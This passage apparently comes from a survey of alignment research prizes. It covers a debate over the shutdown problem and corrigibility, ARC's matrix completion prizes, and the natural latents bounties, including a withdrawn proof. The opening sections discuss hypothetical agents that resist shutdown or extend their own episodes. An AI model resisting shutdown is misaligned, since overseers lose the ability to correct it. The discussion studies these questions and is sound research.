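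In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) disputes both halves of the entry. He argues that Thornley's theorem describes what an agent wants before anyone has asked it to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. He adds that a request to shut down is also a warning that carrying on may be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about human wishes will not be indifferent to whether it defied them. Thornley had replied to a similar point that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering with the shutdown button. Thorstad thinks this matters only if the agent is otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. They therefore disagree mostly about how much respect for people to expect from ordinary training, which the theorem doesn't address.

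Thorstad also objects that neutrality about length can make an agent less useful. In a game that lasts two steps, an agent might be able to press a button that adds three more, giving it time to collect extra coins. A neutral agent presses the button only half the time, even if it could collect a thousand coins by doing so. The researchers' measure of usefulness leaves out this loss because it compares the agent only with the best possible result for the length it chose. They acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people normally mean by useful. The loss occurs when an agent decides for itself how long to work, but not when people fix the time.

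### Whether the contest set the right target

Ryan Carey, a winner in the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, thought corrigibility was the wrong condition to aim for. In a comment on Akash's *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* (2023), he pointed out that an agent can obey its shutdown button and never manipulate anyone, yet its overseers may still fail to notice that they are in danger. He and his co-authors had found cases of unsafe behaviour under every earlier corrigibility algorithm.

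Carey proposed a target he called shutdown instructability, which has three parts. The agent obeys an instruction to shut down. The people in charge remain vigilant, meaning they give that instruction when they are in danger. The agent is also cautious, so that stopping it doesn't itself cause a disaster, as it would if the agent were juggling dynamite. Obedience and vigilance together ensure that the agent shuts down when people need it to, and adding caution guarantees safety.

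Many of the entries could still contribute to the first part, obedience, since an agent that resists shutdown is not obedient. But even a perfect solution to the contest's problem would leave the second part, vigilance, open unless someone could show that people will always notice the danger when the agent doesn't manipulate them. Carey acknowledged that people can be vigilant only if they can know whether the agent will harm them, and the vault's owner in ARC's contest had the same difficulty.

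## Prizes for self-contained mathematics, 2022–2024: the matrix completion problems

On 3 May 2023, ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions about square matrices (tables of numbers). A mathematician could attempt them without knowing anything about alignment. Both are about how quickly a computer can deal with a matrix that has gaps in it, when some ways of filling the gaps are not allowed.

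### Tables that nobody can complete

Suppose the table records covariances. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together, and a quantity's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures how much it varies. If *M* is the table for the quantities *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, then the weighted sum *v*₁*y*₁ + … + *v*ₙ*y*ₙ has variance

*v*ᵀ*Mv* = Σᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ.

A symmetric matrix is positive semidefinite (PSD) if multiplying each entry by the weights assigned to its row and column, then adding the results, never gives a negative total, whatever the weights. Covariance matrices are PSD because this total is the variance of a weighted sum of the variables, and a variance can't be negative. A PSD completion of a partly filled matrix keeps the known entries and fills in the others so that the whole matrix is PSD.

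Filling the missing entries with zeros doesn't always give a PSD matrix. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, give an example with three quantities *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each with variance 1. The covariances of *X* with *Y* and of *Y* with *Z* are both 0.9, but the covariance *c* of *X* with *Z* is missing. The variance of *X* − 2*Y* + *Z* is −1.2 + 2*c*, so setting *c* = 0 makes it −1.2, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative. They prefer to guess *c* = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the variance 0.42. Any value of *c* from 0.62 to 1 gives a PSD matrix.

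Some tables have no PSD completion at all:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.9 | ? | −0.9 |
| **2** | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | ? |
| **3** | ? | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **4** | −0.9 | ? | 0.9 | 1 |

Each known covariance is possible by itself, because two quantities with variance 1 can have any covariance between −1 and 1, but the four are not possible together. A PSD matrix with ones on its diagonal is a table of the cosines of the angles between arrows of length 1, one for each row. A cosine of 0.9 means an angle of about 25.8°, so consecutive arrows are 25.8° apart and the fourth can be at most 77.5° from the first. But a cosine of −0.9 requires an angle of 154.2°, so no values for the question marks can make the matrix PSD. The corner entry would have to be at least 0.216, the cosine of 77.5°.

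*Forest Characterization of When SDP-RLT Strengthens RLT for Bilinear Terms* (Watanabe, Sato and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of argument for loops of any length. In a graph of the known entries, each row is a dot and each known off-diagonal entry is a line between two dots. If the lines form no loop, a PSD completion exists as long as every pair is consistent, but if they form a loop, some choice of entries passes every pairwise check and still has no completion. The paper cites a classical theorem about a wider class of patterns, called chordal, in which every loop of four or more dots has a line cutting across it. For these patterns, checking each group of dots that are all joined to one another is enough. ARC wanted an algorithm that worked for every pattern, including one chosen by an adversary.

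### Why ARC wanted a fast method

The questions came from ARC's attempt to predict what a neural network does from its weights. Christiano, Neyman and Xu describe one of the simplest cases. Independent random inputs pass through a layer of weights *A*, which produces *n* intermediate values, and then through a second layer, which outputs weighted sums of those values. The aim is to estimate the variance of each output. Unlike real networks, this one has no nonlinear steps between the layers, so the full table of covariances between the intermediate values is *AA*ᵀ, the product of *A* and its transpose.

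Computing that table the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. A faster method is to compute only *m* of the covariances, using *n* multiplications for each, and treat the others as zero. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 50,000, this takes 500 million multiplications instead of a trillion.

Treating the uncomputed covariances as zero can give a negative variance, which is impossible, for the reason the three quantities showed. Take five intermediate values, each with variance 1 and a covariance of 0.9 with the next. If the other covariances are set to zero, the estimated variance of *y*₁ − *y*₂ + *y*₃ − *y*₄ + *y*₅ is −2.2. Filling them in with products of the known covariances (0.81 for values two places apart, 0.729 for three, and so on) gives about +1. A computer can apply this rule very quickly when the known covariances form a chain or a tree, but the three researchers didn't know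 whether it could be extended to other patterns. They also rejected rounding negative estimates up to zero, because that amounts to assuming that the uncomputed terms exactly cancel the computed ones.

A fast way to find a PSD completion would have given a possible variance for every output at once. The three researchers expected some readers to think this unimportant, because anyone who can run the slower calculation can track every covariance. They were using covariances as a test case for a harder problem that worried them. The same failure occurs when an estimator tracks relationships among more than two quantities at a time, and they knew no remedy for that case without an exponential slowdown.

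### The two questions

ARC's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* put them as follows, in slightly different notation:

1. Given *m* entries of an *n* × *n* matrix, including the diagonal, can an algorithm tell in time Õ(*nm*) whether the matrix has a PSD completion?
2. Given an *n* × *n* matrix *A* and a set of *m* entries of *AA*ᵀ, with *m* at least proportional to *n*, can an algorithm find in time Õ(*nm*) some PSD matrix that agrees with *AA*ᵀ in those entries?

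The notation Õ(*nm*) means that the number of steps grows no faster than *n* times *m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the second question, a completion exists because *AA*ᵀ is one. The difficulty is finding a completion faster than *AA*ᵀ can be computed.

ARC offered the same $5,000 for a proof that no such algorithm exists, and the proof could rest on any hardness assumption already in the literature. For the first question, it was enough to show that the task is at least as hard as multiplying two full matrices or testing whether a full matrix is PSD. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. It would also consider smaller prizes for partial progress and for anything that helped it realise it should give up. The offer was to last three months, but Christiano later extended it to the end of September.

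Christiano's original wording of the first question didn't say that the diagonal was known. In the discussion below *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, he suggested that an algorithm could delete any row whose diagonal entry was missing, along with the matching column. A reader replied with a counterexample, the two-by-two matrix with rows (?, 1) and (1, 0). Deleting the first row and column leaves a single 0, which is PSD, but no value for the missing entry makes the full matrix PSD, because a quantity with zero variance can't have a covariance of 1 with anything. Jacob Hilton, a winner of the ELK contest, found a similar example with no zeros in it, and Christiano changed the question.

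### The price of precision

Computers round their numbers, so ARC set a tolerance ε. An algorithm could treat a matrix as PSD if none of its eigenvalues was below −ε. In terms of variances, this means that no weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 has a variance below −ε. ARC wanted the running time to depend only logarithmically on ε, and the alternative, polynomial dependence, is far more expensive at high precision:

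| Tolerance ε | Logarithmic: log₂(1/ε) | Polynomial: 1/ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | about 20 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000000001 | about 30 | 1,000,000,000 |

Three more decimal places add ten units of work in the middle column and multiply the work by a thousand in the last.

Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos explained why ARC would probably have to accept polynomial dependence on the precision. Sometimes the natural completion is to fill every gap with zero. An algorithm must then determine whether a matrix consisting mostly of zeros is PSD, which means finding its smallest eigenvalue. One standard method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix. Each multiplication takes only about *m* steps because the zeros can be skipped, but the number of multiplications grows polynomially with the precision. Another method squares the matrix repeatedly. Ten squarings produce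 its 1,024th power, so a few rounds are enough, but squaring fills in the zeros, and each round soon takes as many steps as multiplying full matrices. Each method has only one of the two properties ARC wanted. Bagchi and Stavrianos said that this suggested, but did not prove, that the problem was hard.

Christiano came to agree, writing that he now "pretty strongly" suspected that no algorithm could answer the first question with logarithmic dependence. He offered a prize for an easier version, which allowed a running time of *nm*/ε. An algorithm had to distinguish matrices with no PSD completion from those with a PSD completion whose smallest eigenvalue was at least ε times its largest.

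The four-row table shows how this concession made the problem easier. With 0.216 in the corner, the table has exactly one PSD completion, in which all four arrows lie in a plane and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. With any lower entry there, it has none. Telling 0.216 from 0.2159 takes a lot of precision, but under the revised question an algorithm could reject both. Christiano added that he didn't expect new submissions to win and wouldn't recommend that anyone start working on the problem.

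### What people sent in

Christiano announced on 20 December 2023 that nobody had solved either problem. ARC's *Matrix completion prize results* describes several submissions as useful, and ARC awarded three prizes of $500 each. Bagchi and Stavrianos shared one for their analysis.

Shalev Ben-David, a complexity theorist, won another for a reduction to computing the γ₂ norm, a measure of a matrix's size. A reduction turns one problem into another, so that a method for the second also solves the first. If every covariance between two groups of quantities is known, but none within either group, the γ₂ norm of the known covariances is the smallest shared variance that allows a PSD completion. In the four-row table, rows 1 and 3 form one group and rows 2 and 4 the other. The norm is 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27, but the table gives every quantity a variance of only 1, so it has no PSD completion.

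Elad Hazan, who worked at Princeton and Google DeepMind, won the third prize for solving a related problem and pointing ARC to a paper. Hazan had co-written *Partial Matrix Completion* (Hazan, Kalai and colleagues, 2022), on identifying which missing entries of a matrix can be filled in with confidence.

In the public discussion, one reader said the first question was very likely NP-hard, citing a proof about completions of limited rank, where rank is the number of dimensions the arrows span. The reader withdrew the claim after noticing that ARC had not limited the rank.

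Another proposal for the second question was to make the pattern chordal by computing some extra entries of *AA*ᵀ, which the time limit allows. The proposer thought this sounded too good to be true and asked for counterexamples. Typical large random graphs with three lines at each dot are counterexamples, because making the pattern chordal requires a number of extra lines proportional to *n*², far too many to compute in the time allowed.

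A latecomer solved the second question in a couple of hours, assuming that the diagonal didn't have to be correct. The method makes a small matrix for each known pair and adds the matrices together. But it counts a value's variance once for every pair it belongs to, so a value with ten tracked covariances would seem to have ten times its real variance. Someone also tried GPT-4, which produced a wrong solution to the first question and, when asked to check it, answered that the problem was open.

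### What ARC concluded

ARC mainly concluded that the problems are hard and that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution. Christiano guessed that an algorithm with polynomial dependence on ε was possible but would be hard to find.

ARC also lowered its requirements. In early 2023 it had hoped for an estimator that never implied a negative variance for any weighted sum, however few covariances it had tracked. It now expected to guarantee this only for sums that someone had asked about. In the example with *X*, *Y* and *Z*, the estimator could leave the missing covariance at 0 until someone asked about *X* − 2*Y* + *Z*. It might then raise that covariance to 0.6, which would make the variance of the sum zero. The variance of *X* − 1.8*Y* + *Z* would still be −0.04, and the estimator would correct this only when someone asked about that sum too.

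The $5,000 bounty had gone unclaimed for five months, but that was only part of the reason for the change. Eric Neyman, an ARC researcher, had also proved a related theorem, which was much stronger evidence. It concerns the broader requirement that if an argument shows a quantity is never negative for any input, estimates of it should ideally never be negative either. Neyman showed that no fast estimator can guarantee this along with ARC's other conditions unless P = PP, which would make a vast range of apparently intractable counting problems easy.

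### Angell's algorithms

Less than three weeks after ARC announced the results, Rico Angell of the University of Massachusetts Amherst showed how to get polynomial dependence on the precision. *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (Angell, 2024) treats both questions as semidefinite programs, a standard type of optimisation problem in which the unknown is a PSD matrix.

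For the first question, the algorithm searches for evidence that no completion exists, in the form of a second PSD matrix with zeros wherever the original has gaps. When two PSD matrices are multiplied entry by entry, the sum of the products can't be negative. The zeros cancel whatever might go in the gaps, so a negative sum proves that no PSD completion exists. For the four-row table, a suitable second matrix has 1 on the diagonal, −0.7 wherever the table has 0.9, and 0.7 wherever it has −0.9. The sum is 4 − 8 × 0.63 = −1.04.

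Angell searches for such a matrix with a method that spends most of each iteration finding one eigenvector of a sparse matrix. Its running time is the smaller of Õ(*nm*/ε) and Õ(*m*/ε^1.5). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the method takes about 1.6 billion operations for the earlier sizes of *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 50,000 when ε = 0.001, compared with a trillion for ordinary matrix multiplication. When ε = 0.000001, it takes 50 trillion, which is more than matrix multiplication takes.

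The analysis of the first question seems to have a gap. Angell defines precision by the lowest value of the quantity that the algorithm minimises. But when no completion exists, that quantity can be negative, and doubling every number in the second matrix doubles it, so it has no lowest value. One could instead define precision by how far the nearest PSD matrix is from the known entries. The dependence on ε would probably still be polynomial, though perhaps with a different power.

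This difficulty doesn't arise in the second question, because a completion always exists. There the algorithm returns a matrix that is exactly PSD but matches the known entries only to within ε, and its running time grows at least as fast as 1/ε². Correcting the entries afterwards lowers each eigenvalue by at most about ε, so the result also satisfies ARC's tolerance.

Angell thought these results somewhat supported ARC's view that logarithmic dependence was unlikely unless an algorithm took *n*³ time. They support the optimistic part of Christiano's guess, but an algorithm with polynomial dependence doesn't rule out a better one. Later hardness results don't answer the question either. *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2025) proves that even approximate PSD completion is NP-hard if the completed matrix must have low rank, the same restriction that had misled the reader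 in 2023. No published algorithm or lower bound appears to resolve either question as ARC first asked it.

### Reaching theorists with a thinner question

ARC spent $1,500, about half a percent of what it had paid for ELK proposals, and attracted the attention of people with established careers in other fields, such as Hazan and Ben-David. Stavrianos was less of an outsider, having done an alignment research project under Alexander Turner, a winner of the AI Alignment Prize. The literature on PSD completions was already large, so entrants could also point ARC to work it might have missed. One reader, delighted to see a well-defined problem, called it "a little taste of not being a pre-paradigmic field".

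A solution, however, would have done little for alignment. It would have sped up one calculation, for a network with no nonlinear steps, that computers can already do exactly but more slowly. ARC would still have had to extend the method to real networks and to relationships among many quantities, which might not have been possible. ELK entrants had to learn why ARC cared about their problem, but people who solved this one would have learned that only if they read the paper behind it.

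A lower bound might have been the more valuable result for ARC, since it would have ruled out a line of research that the partial answers only made look less promising. ARC kept trying to estimate what networks do from their weights, and in 2026 it posed a version of that problem to outside researchers.

### A larger prize for a less accessible theory

Another offer from the same period asked for mathematics that was not self-contained. In September 2022 the Israeli nonprofit ALTER promised $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, with a deadline of 1 October 2023. An entry had to contain a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or a new and unexpected definition with "an array of natural properties". Eligible topics included agents that face irreversible mistakes (the problem behind Kosoy's winning entry of 2017) and several branches of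 a theory that Kosoy and a collaborator had developed.

Kosoy was to choose three finalists, and a panel would then score each out of 16. A finalist needed at least 12 points to win. Whether a theorem is difficult or a definition natural is a matter of opinion, so ALTER tried to clarify the standard by listing earlier theorems and definitions that would have qualified.

ALTER's prize drew one submission in more than a year, and it wasn't good enough to win. The prize was ten times what ARC offered for either matrix problem, so the low turnout probably wasn't due to a lack of money. A mathematician could understand ARC's questions in an afternoon and might earn $500 for a good comment, whereas a contestant for ALTER's prize had to learn a specialised theory and then produce a substantial result in it, with no payment promised for anything less. Kosoy mainly wanted to find researchers to hire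 who could work with little guidance, so ALTER promised contestants no mentoring, though Kosoy expected to be available to comment on well-written proposals. One reader replied that they were "far from good enough" to contribute.

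## The natural latents bounties of 2025

On 21 April 2025, John Wentworth, who had judged the AI Alignment Awards, and his collaborator David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about probability. Within three weeks they offered another $500 for a stronger conjecture. Both problems were self-contained mathematics, like ARC's matrix problems. But ARC's questions concerned a simplified test case, while Wentworth and Lorell wrote in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* that they expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the first conjecture.

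### When one agent can translate another's concepts

Two people, or a person and an AI, can make the same predictions about the world and still think about it in different terms. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one set of terms is guaranteed to be translatable into the other. In their setup, Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a latent, a variable that neither of them observes directly. Bob's latent can be anything, provided that once he knows it, learning *X*₁ doesn't help him predict *X*₂ any better. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knew Bob's latent could work out hers.

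She can be sure exactly when her latent Λ meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** given Λ, the two observations are independent.
- **Redundancy:** each observation alone is enough to determine Λ.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Someone can find the temperature from either of two distant parts of the gas, and once they know it, they learn nothing about one part from the details of the other.

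The proof is short. Alice's latent is a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. These are independent given Bob's latent, so Alice's latent must be independent of itself once Bob's latent is given. Only a constant is independent of itself, so Bob's latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent, because *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent given either one. Alice's latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observation determines it.

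An honest reporter in the ELK problem would require this kind of guarantee that the predictor's variables contain the information people care about. But the theorem only shows that a translation exists. It doesn't limit how complicated the translation is, and most of ARC's counterexamples depended on complicated translations.

### Measuring the errors

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits. The entropy of a variable *Y* is the average uncertainty about its value,

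*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *P*(*y*) log₂ *P*(*y*).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains after someone learns *X*, and it is zero when *X* determines *Y*. Conditional mutual information,

*I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) = *H*(*Y* | *Z*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*),

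is how much *X* tells someone about *Y* if they already know *Z*. It is zero when *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*.

Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if all three of these quantities are at most ε:

*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ), *I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) and *I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂).

It is a deterministic natural latent with error ε if the same is true of

*I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ), *H*(Λ | *X*₁) and *H*(Λ | *X*₂).

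The stochastic definition requires that someone who has seen one observation learn little more about Λ from the other, while the deterministic definition requires that they already be nearly certain of Λ. Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, but the converse is false. For example, if Λ also records an unrelated coin toss, the stochastic errors stay the same, but *H*(Λ | *X*₁) rises by one bit because neither observation gives any information about the toss.

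A more natural example is a coin with an unknown bias that Alice and Bob each flip many times. The bias explains why their results are similar. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that Bob's flips give Alice about half a bit of extra information about the bias, however long the two runs are, because doubling the data halves the variance of her estimate. The stochastic error is therefore about 0.5. But if Λ records the bias to more decimal places than the flips can determine, every extra digit adds about 3.3 bits to *H*(Λ | *X*₁).

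The deterministic version, which Wentworth and Lorell had set out in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* in 2024, has simpler proofs. It also lets them say that Alice's latent is approximately a function of Bob's. With stochastic latents they needed an extra assumption, that the two agents' latents are related only through the environment. But they worried that the deterministic version would leave out many realistic cases. Their first conjecture was that it leaves out nothing important, because whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with an error not much larger.

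### The exact case

With no error at all, the conjecture is easy to prove. Suppose one neighbour hears a pet through the wall and another sees the toy it has left in the garden. These invented probabilities cover every combination:

| | Bone | Stick | Ball of wool | Toy mouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bark** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Growl** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Miaow** | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
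| **Purr** | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Let Λ be any latent whose three stochastic errors are zero. A bark and a bone can occur together, and someone who knows one learns nothing more about Λ from the other. The bark alone and the bone alone must therefore lead to the same beliefs about Λ. A bone can also occur with a growl, and a growl with a stick, so all four observations lead to the same beliefs. These four form one block, and the other four observations form another.

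The block label, here "dog" or "cat", is the deterministic latent that the conjecture requires. Either neighbour can tell which block they are in, so both conditional entropies are zero. Within a block, the observations carry no information about Λ, so Λ carries none about them. The sound and the toy are independent given Λ, so they must also be independent given the block label. If Λ had recorded the animal and an unrelated coin toss, this construction would have removed the toss.

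### Two flips of a coin

Now suppose that a coin's chance of heads (its bias) is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, and that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two flips of it. The flips agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Once one flip is known, the uncertainty about the other is the entropy of an 18 percent chance, 0.680 bits, so the flips share 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits. If the first flip is heads, the bias is 0.9 with probability 90 percent, which leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the bias. The second flip reduces this by 0.680 − 0.469 = 0.211 bits on average.

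| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy errors, stochastic | Redundancy errors, deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bias | 0 | 0.211 and 0.211 | 0.469 and 0.469 |
| A constant | 0.320 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| The first flip | 0 | 0 and 0.680 | 0 and 0.680 |

The bias is a stochastic natural latent with error 0.211. The best deterministic latent in the table is the constant, whose error of 0.320 is the lowest of any function of the two flips. The deterministic error is about 1.5 times the stochastic one, which agrees with the conjecture.

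The block argument doesn't help here. All four results of the two flips are possible, so they form a single block and the block label is constant. A constant is the best choice for this coin, but if the possible biases were 0.05 and 0.95, it would have an error of 0.547, compared with 0.286 for the bias. Even if the flips disagreed only once in a billion times, heads and tails would still fall into one block, and the argument would discard a nearly perfect latent. A proof of the approximate case needs a rule for which rare combinations to ignore, and the rule has to work for every possible distribution.

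### What the bounties promised

Wentworth and Lorell asked for a proof that the deterministic error is "roughly" ε. They said 2ε or 3ε would be fine, but a much larger bound might be a judgement call. The bound had to shrink to zero with ε and also hold when ε was large. They might pay part of the bounty for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out anything like the conjecture.

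For the second bounty, the offerers added that they might divide the money among people who posted major intermediate steps, to encourage sharing. The statements were precise, but they still had to judge how good a bound needed to be, how much a counterexample was worth and who had contributed what.

One reader said the task was attractive even at $500 because someone with mathematical ability but no specialist knowledge might solve it. It required little background and only a single theorem, and probably fewer than ten people had worked on it, for a short time.

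### What people tried

Several people tried to make a stochastic latent deterministic by throwing away detail. One imagined 32 coins whose chances of heads rise in equal steps from 0 to 1, each with a five-digit binary label. Someone picks a coin and flips it 200 times, then another 200. For a nearly fair coin, estimating the chance of heads from 200 flips has a typical error of 3.5 percentage points, more than the 3.2 points between neighbouring coins, so the last digits of the label are partly guesswork.

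Dropping all but the first digit fixes that, because either batch nearly always shows whether heads is more or less likely than tails. But the first digit alone doesn't explain why a batch with 190 heads tends to come with another of about 190. Cutting digits lowers the redundancy errors and raises the mediation error, so a proof would need a cut-off that keeps both small. One of the people offering the bounty called this a good angle of attack and one of the main ones he would try.

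Others suggested grouping values of Λ that predict nearly the same observations, or grouping observations that suggest nearly the same Λ. Nobody completed either argument. The person working on the second got stuck on the case of two coin flips, because no general recipe seemed to switch from the bias to the constant at the right point (a bias of about 0.08). One of the offerers had also told this person that a function of the observations would not work, since it makes some probabilities exactly zero, but agreed that this advice was wrong after another participant questioned it. Someone else outlined a proof and tried unsuccessfully to have Google's Gemini complete it.

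The most informative reply was a numerical example. It amounts to the coin with a bias of 0.1 or 0.9, with one change. Each flip still lands on the coin's likelier side 90 percent of the time, but with probability 0.44 the second flip copies the first. The bias becomes a better stochastic latent, with errors of 0.089, 0.091 and 0.091. As deterministic latents, the bias, a constant and the first flip have errors of 0.469, 0.528 and 0.472, all more than five times as large as the stochastic errors.

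A less obvious choice, a variable that records only whether both flips came up heads, does better. Its deterministic error is 0.236, or 2.6 times the stochastic error, and no function of the two flips has a lower one. A bound of 2ε is therefore impossible for functions of the observations. One participant also reported that a computer search easily found other distributions where the ratio was above 5 for every candidate tried. In the two-flip example, Λ already had only two values, so removing detail could not fully solve the problem.

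The size of the gap also depends on whether one takes the largest of the three errors or their sum. The bias has a total error of 0.271 as a stochastic latent, and the first flip has one of 0.472 as a deterministic latent, a ratio of only 1.7. Later work on the conjecture mostly used sums.

### A proof announced and withdrawn

Nobody sent in a proof. Wentworth and Lorell spent most of four months on the problem themselves, and on 22 August 2025 they announced that they had solved it and closed the bounty. Their bound was 9ε, three times the largest bound they had told outsiders they would accept.

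Their proof began by replacing Λ with a new latent, drawn at random from the distribution of Λ given *X*₂ alone. Someone who knows *X*₂ then learns nothing about the new latent from *X*₁, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. They had argued in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the other redundancy error grows to at most 9ε. Next they considered latents of this kind whose errors cannot all be reduced further. If two values of such a latent can occur with the same observations, merging them increases none of the errors, and after enough merging the observations determine the latent.

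The mistake was in the resampling step. The errors in this theory are all cases of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution *Q* stands in for a distribution *P*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)).

This quantity doesn't behave like a distance, because the divergence from *P* to *R* can be much larger than the sum of the divergences from *P* to *Q* and from *Q* to *R*. But when two distributions are nearly the same, the divergence is close to a squared geometric distance, which is much easier to work with. Wentworth and Lorell observed that they could shrink every error in proportion by making the latent blank most of the time, and concluded that they only had to prove the result for tiny errors, where they could use the squared distance.

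But the formula is accurate only if the ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is close to 1, and blanking the latent shrinks the important probabilities together without changing their ratios. If an event has a probability of 1 percent under *P* and 0.1 percent under *Q*, the geometric formula gives a divergence about a third too low, and the same is true if both probabilities are a million times smaller. If one probability is a thousand times the other, the formula gives less than a third of the true value.

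Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the flaw in October, after about twenty hours of work. They had begun a project with Dovetail, a group that runs a research fellowship, to get experience with proofs about natural latents. They had planned to try for the bounty, but it closed just before they started, so they worked through the published proof and tried to improve its bound. They also had a numerical counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, though one of them had spent a full day convinced that this was a rounding error. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar results in their own tests and had dismissed them as rounding errors.

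Lorell and Wentworth checked the objection in public over the following days. They first replied that the troublesome term might still vanish, then accepted the counterexample and found a family of cases in which the error grows without limit, so no larger constant could make the lemma true. They put the chance that the flaw was fatal to "a pretty big chunk of our theory" at more than 80 percent. The forum post introducing *Natural Latents*, which had relied on the new proof, now carries a note that the proof failed. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on that proof, but Lorell and Wentworth can no longer be sure that a theory of deterministic latents covers the stochastic cases too.

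They salvaged something from the resampling step. Let *Q* be the distribution obtained by making Λ depend only on *X*₁, let *S* be the one obtained by making it depend only on *X*₂, and let *R* be the result of doing the first and then the second. With help from a language model, they proved that

*D*(*P* ‖ *R*) ≤ *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) + *D*(*P* ‖ *S*).

This bounds how far two rounds of resampling move the distribution from the original. The failed proof needed a bound on how far the second round moves it from the result of the first, which can grow without limit. On 31 October Lorell published a proof of the resampling lemma for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, so one extreme ratio can't make it very large. But he was not sure whether to rebuild the rest of the theory on that measure.

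### Partial results

Harwood and Gillen then tried to prove the conjecture themselves. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* starts from three latents that are available for any pair of observations. A constant has error *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂), a copy of *X*₁ has error *H*(*X*₁ | *X*₂), and a copy of *X*₂ has error *H*(*X*₂ | *X*₁). The smallest of these errors is therefore an upper limit on the error of the best deterministic latent. Showing that no stochastic latent has an error far below this limit would prove the conjecture.

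A reader showed that this can't work in general. Suppose the two observations are strings of 200 random bits, with the first 100 bits the same in both and the rest independent. Each of the three latents then has an error of 100 bits. But the shared half of the string is a deterministic natural latent with no error, so a proof has to cover latents that copy part of an observation.

Harwood and Gillen came closest in the simplest case, where each observation has two equally likely values, as with the flips above. They found a formula for the best stochastic latent and showed that no small change to it lowers the sum of its errors, though they didn't rule out a better latent of a quite different form. If the formula is right, the best deterministic latent's errors add up to at most 1.82 times those of the best stochastic latent. Tens of hours of computer searches, including some on observations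 with three values, found no worse ratio, except for a few that turned out to be search failures. They took this as moderately strong evidence for the conjecture but had no good lead on a general proof.

The calculations in *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* covered another special case, in which the observations are numbers with a joint normal distribution. The post first derives a rule for any distribution:

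*I*(Λ; *X*₁ | *X*₂) + *I*(Λ; *X*₂ | *X*₁) = *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; Λ) − *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂) + *I*(*X*₁; *X*₂ | Λ).

The two redundancy errors therefore add up to the information in the latent, minus the information the observations share, plus whatever the latent fails to explain. For the coin's bias, the sum is 0.742 − 0.320 + 0 = 0.422, and each error is 0.211.

For normal variables with correlation ρ, the post shows that a latent that explains all of the dependence must have a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) for one of the observations. This lower bound is 0.46 bits when ρ is 0.9 and approaches half a bit as the observations become nearly identical. When they are exactly identical, the error can be zero because either observation can serve as the latent. Results about the exact case can therefore be misleading even for cases very close to it. According to the post, its methods settle the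 bounty question only for normal variables.

These contributions didn't settle the conjecture, but they were useful to Wentworth and Lorell, who had intended to rewrite a paper around the false proof and had already begun to publish work that relied on it. The bounty's terms didn't promise money for finding a mistake in the offerers' own work, and their posts mention no payment for it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's part. The bounty led Harwood and Gillen to the problem, but the error they found was in a full proof published after the bounty had closed. An offerer who wants this kind of help could set aside money for it.

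### The maximal redundant variable

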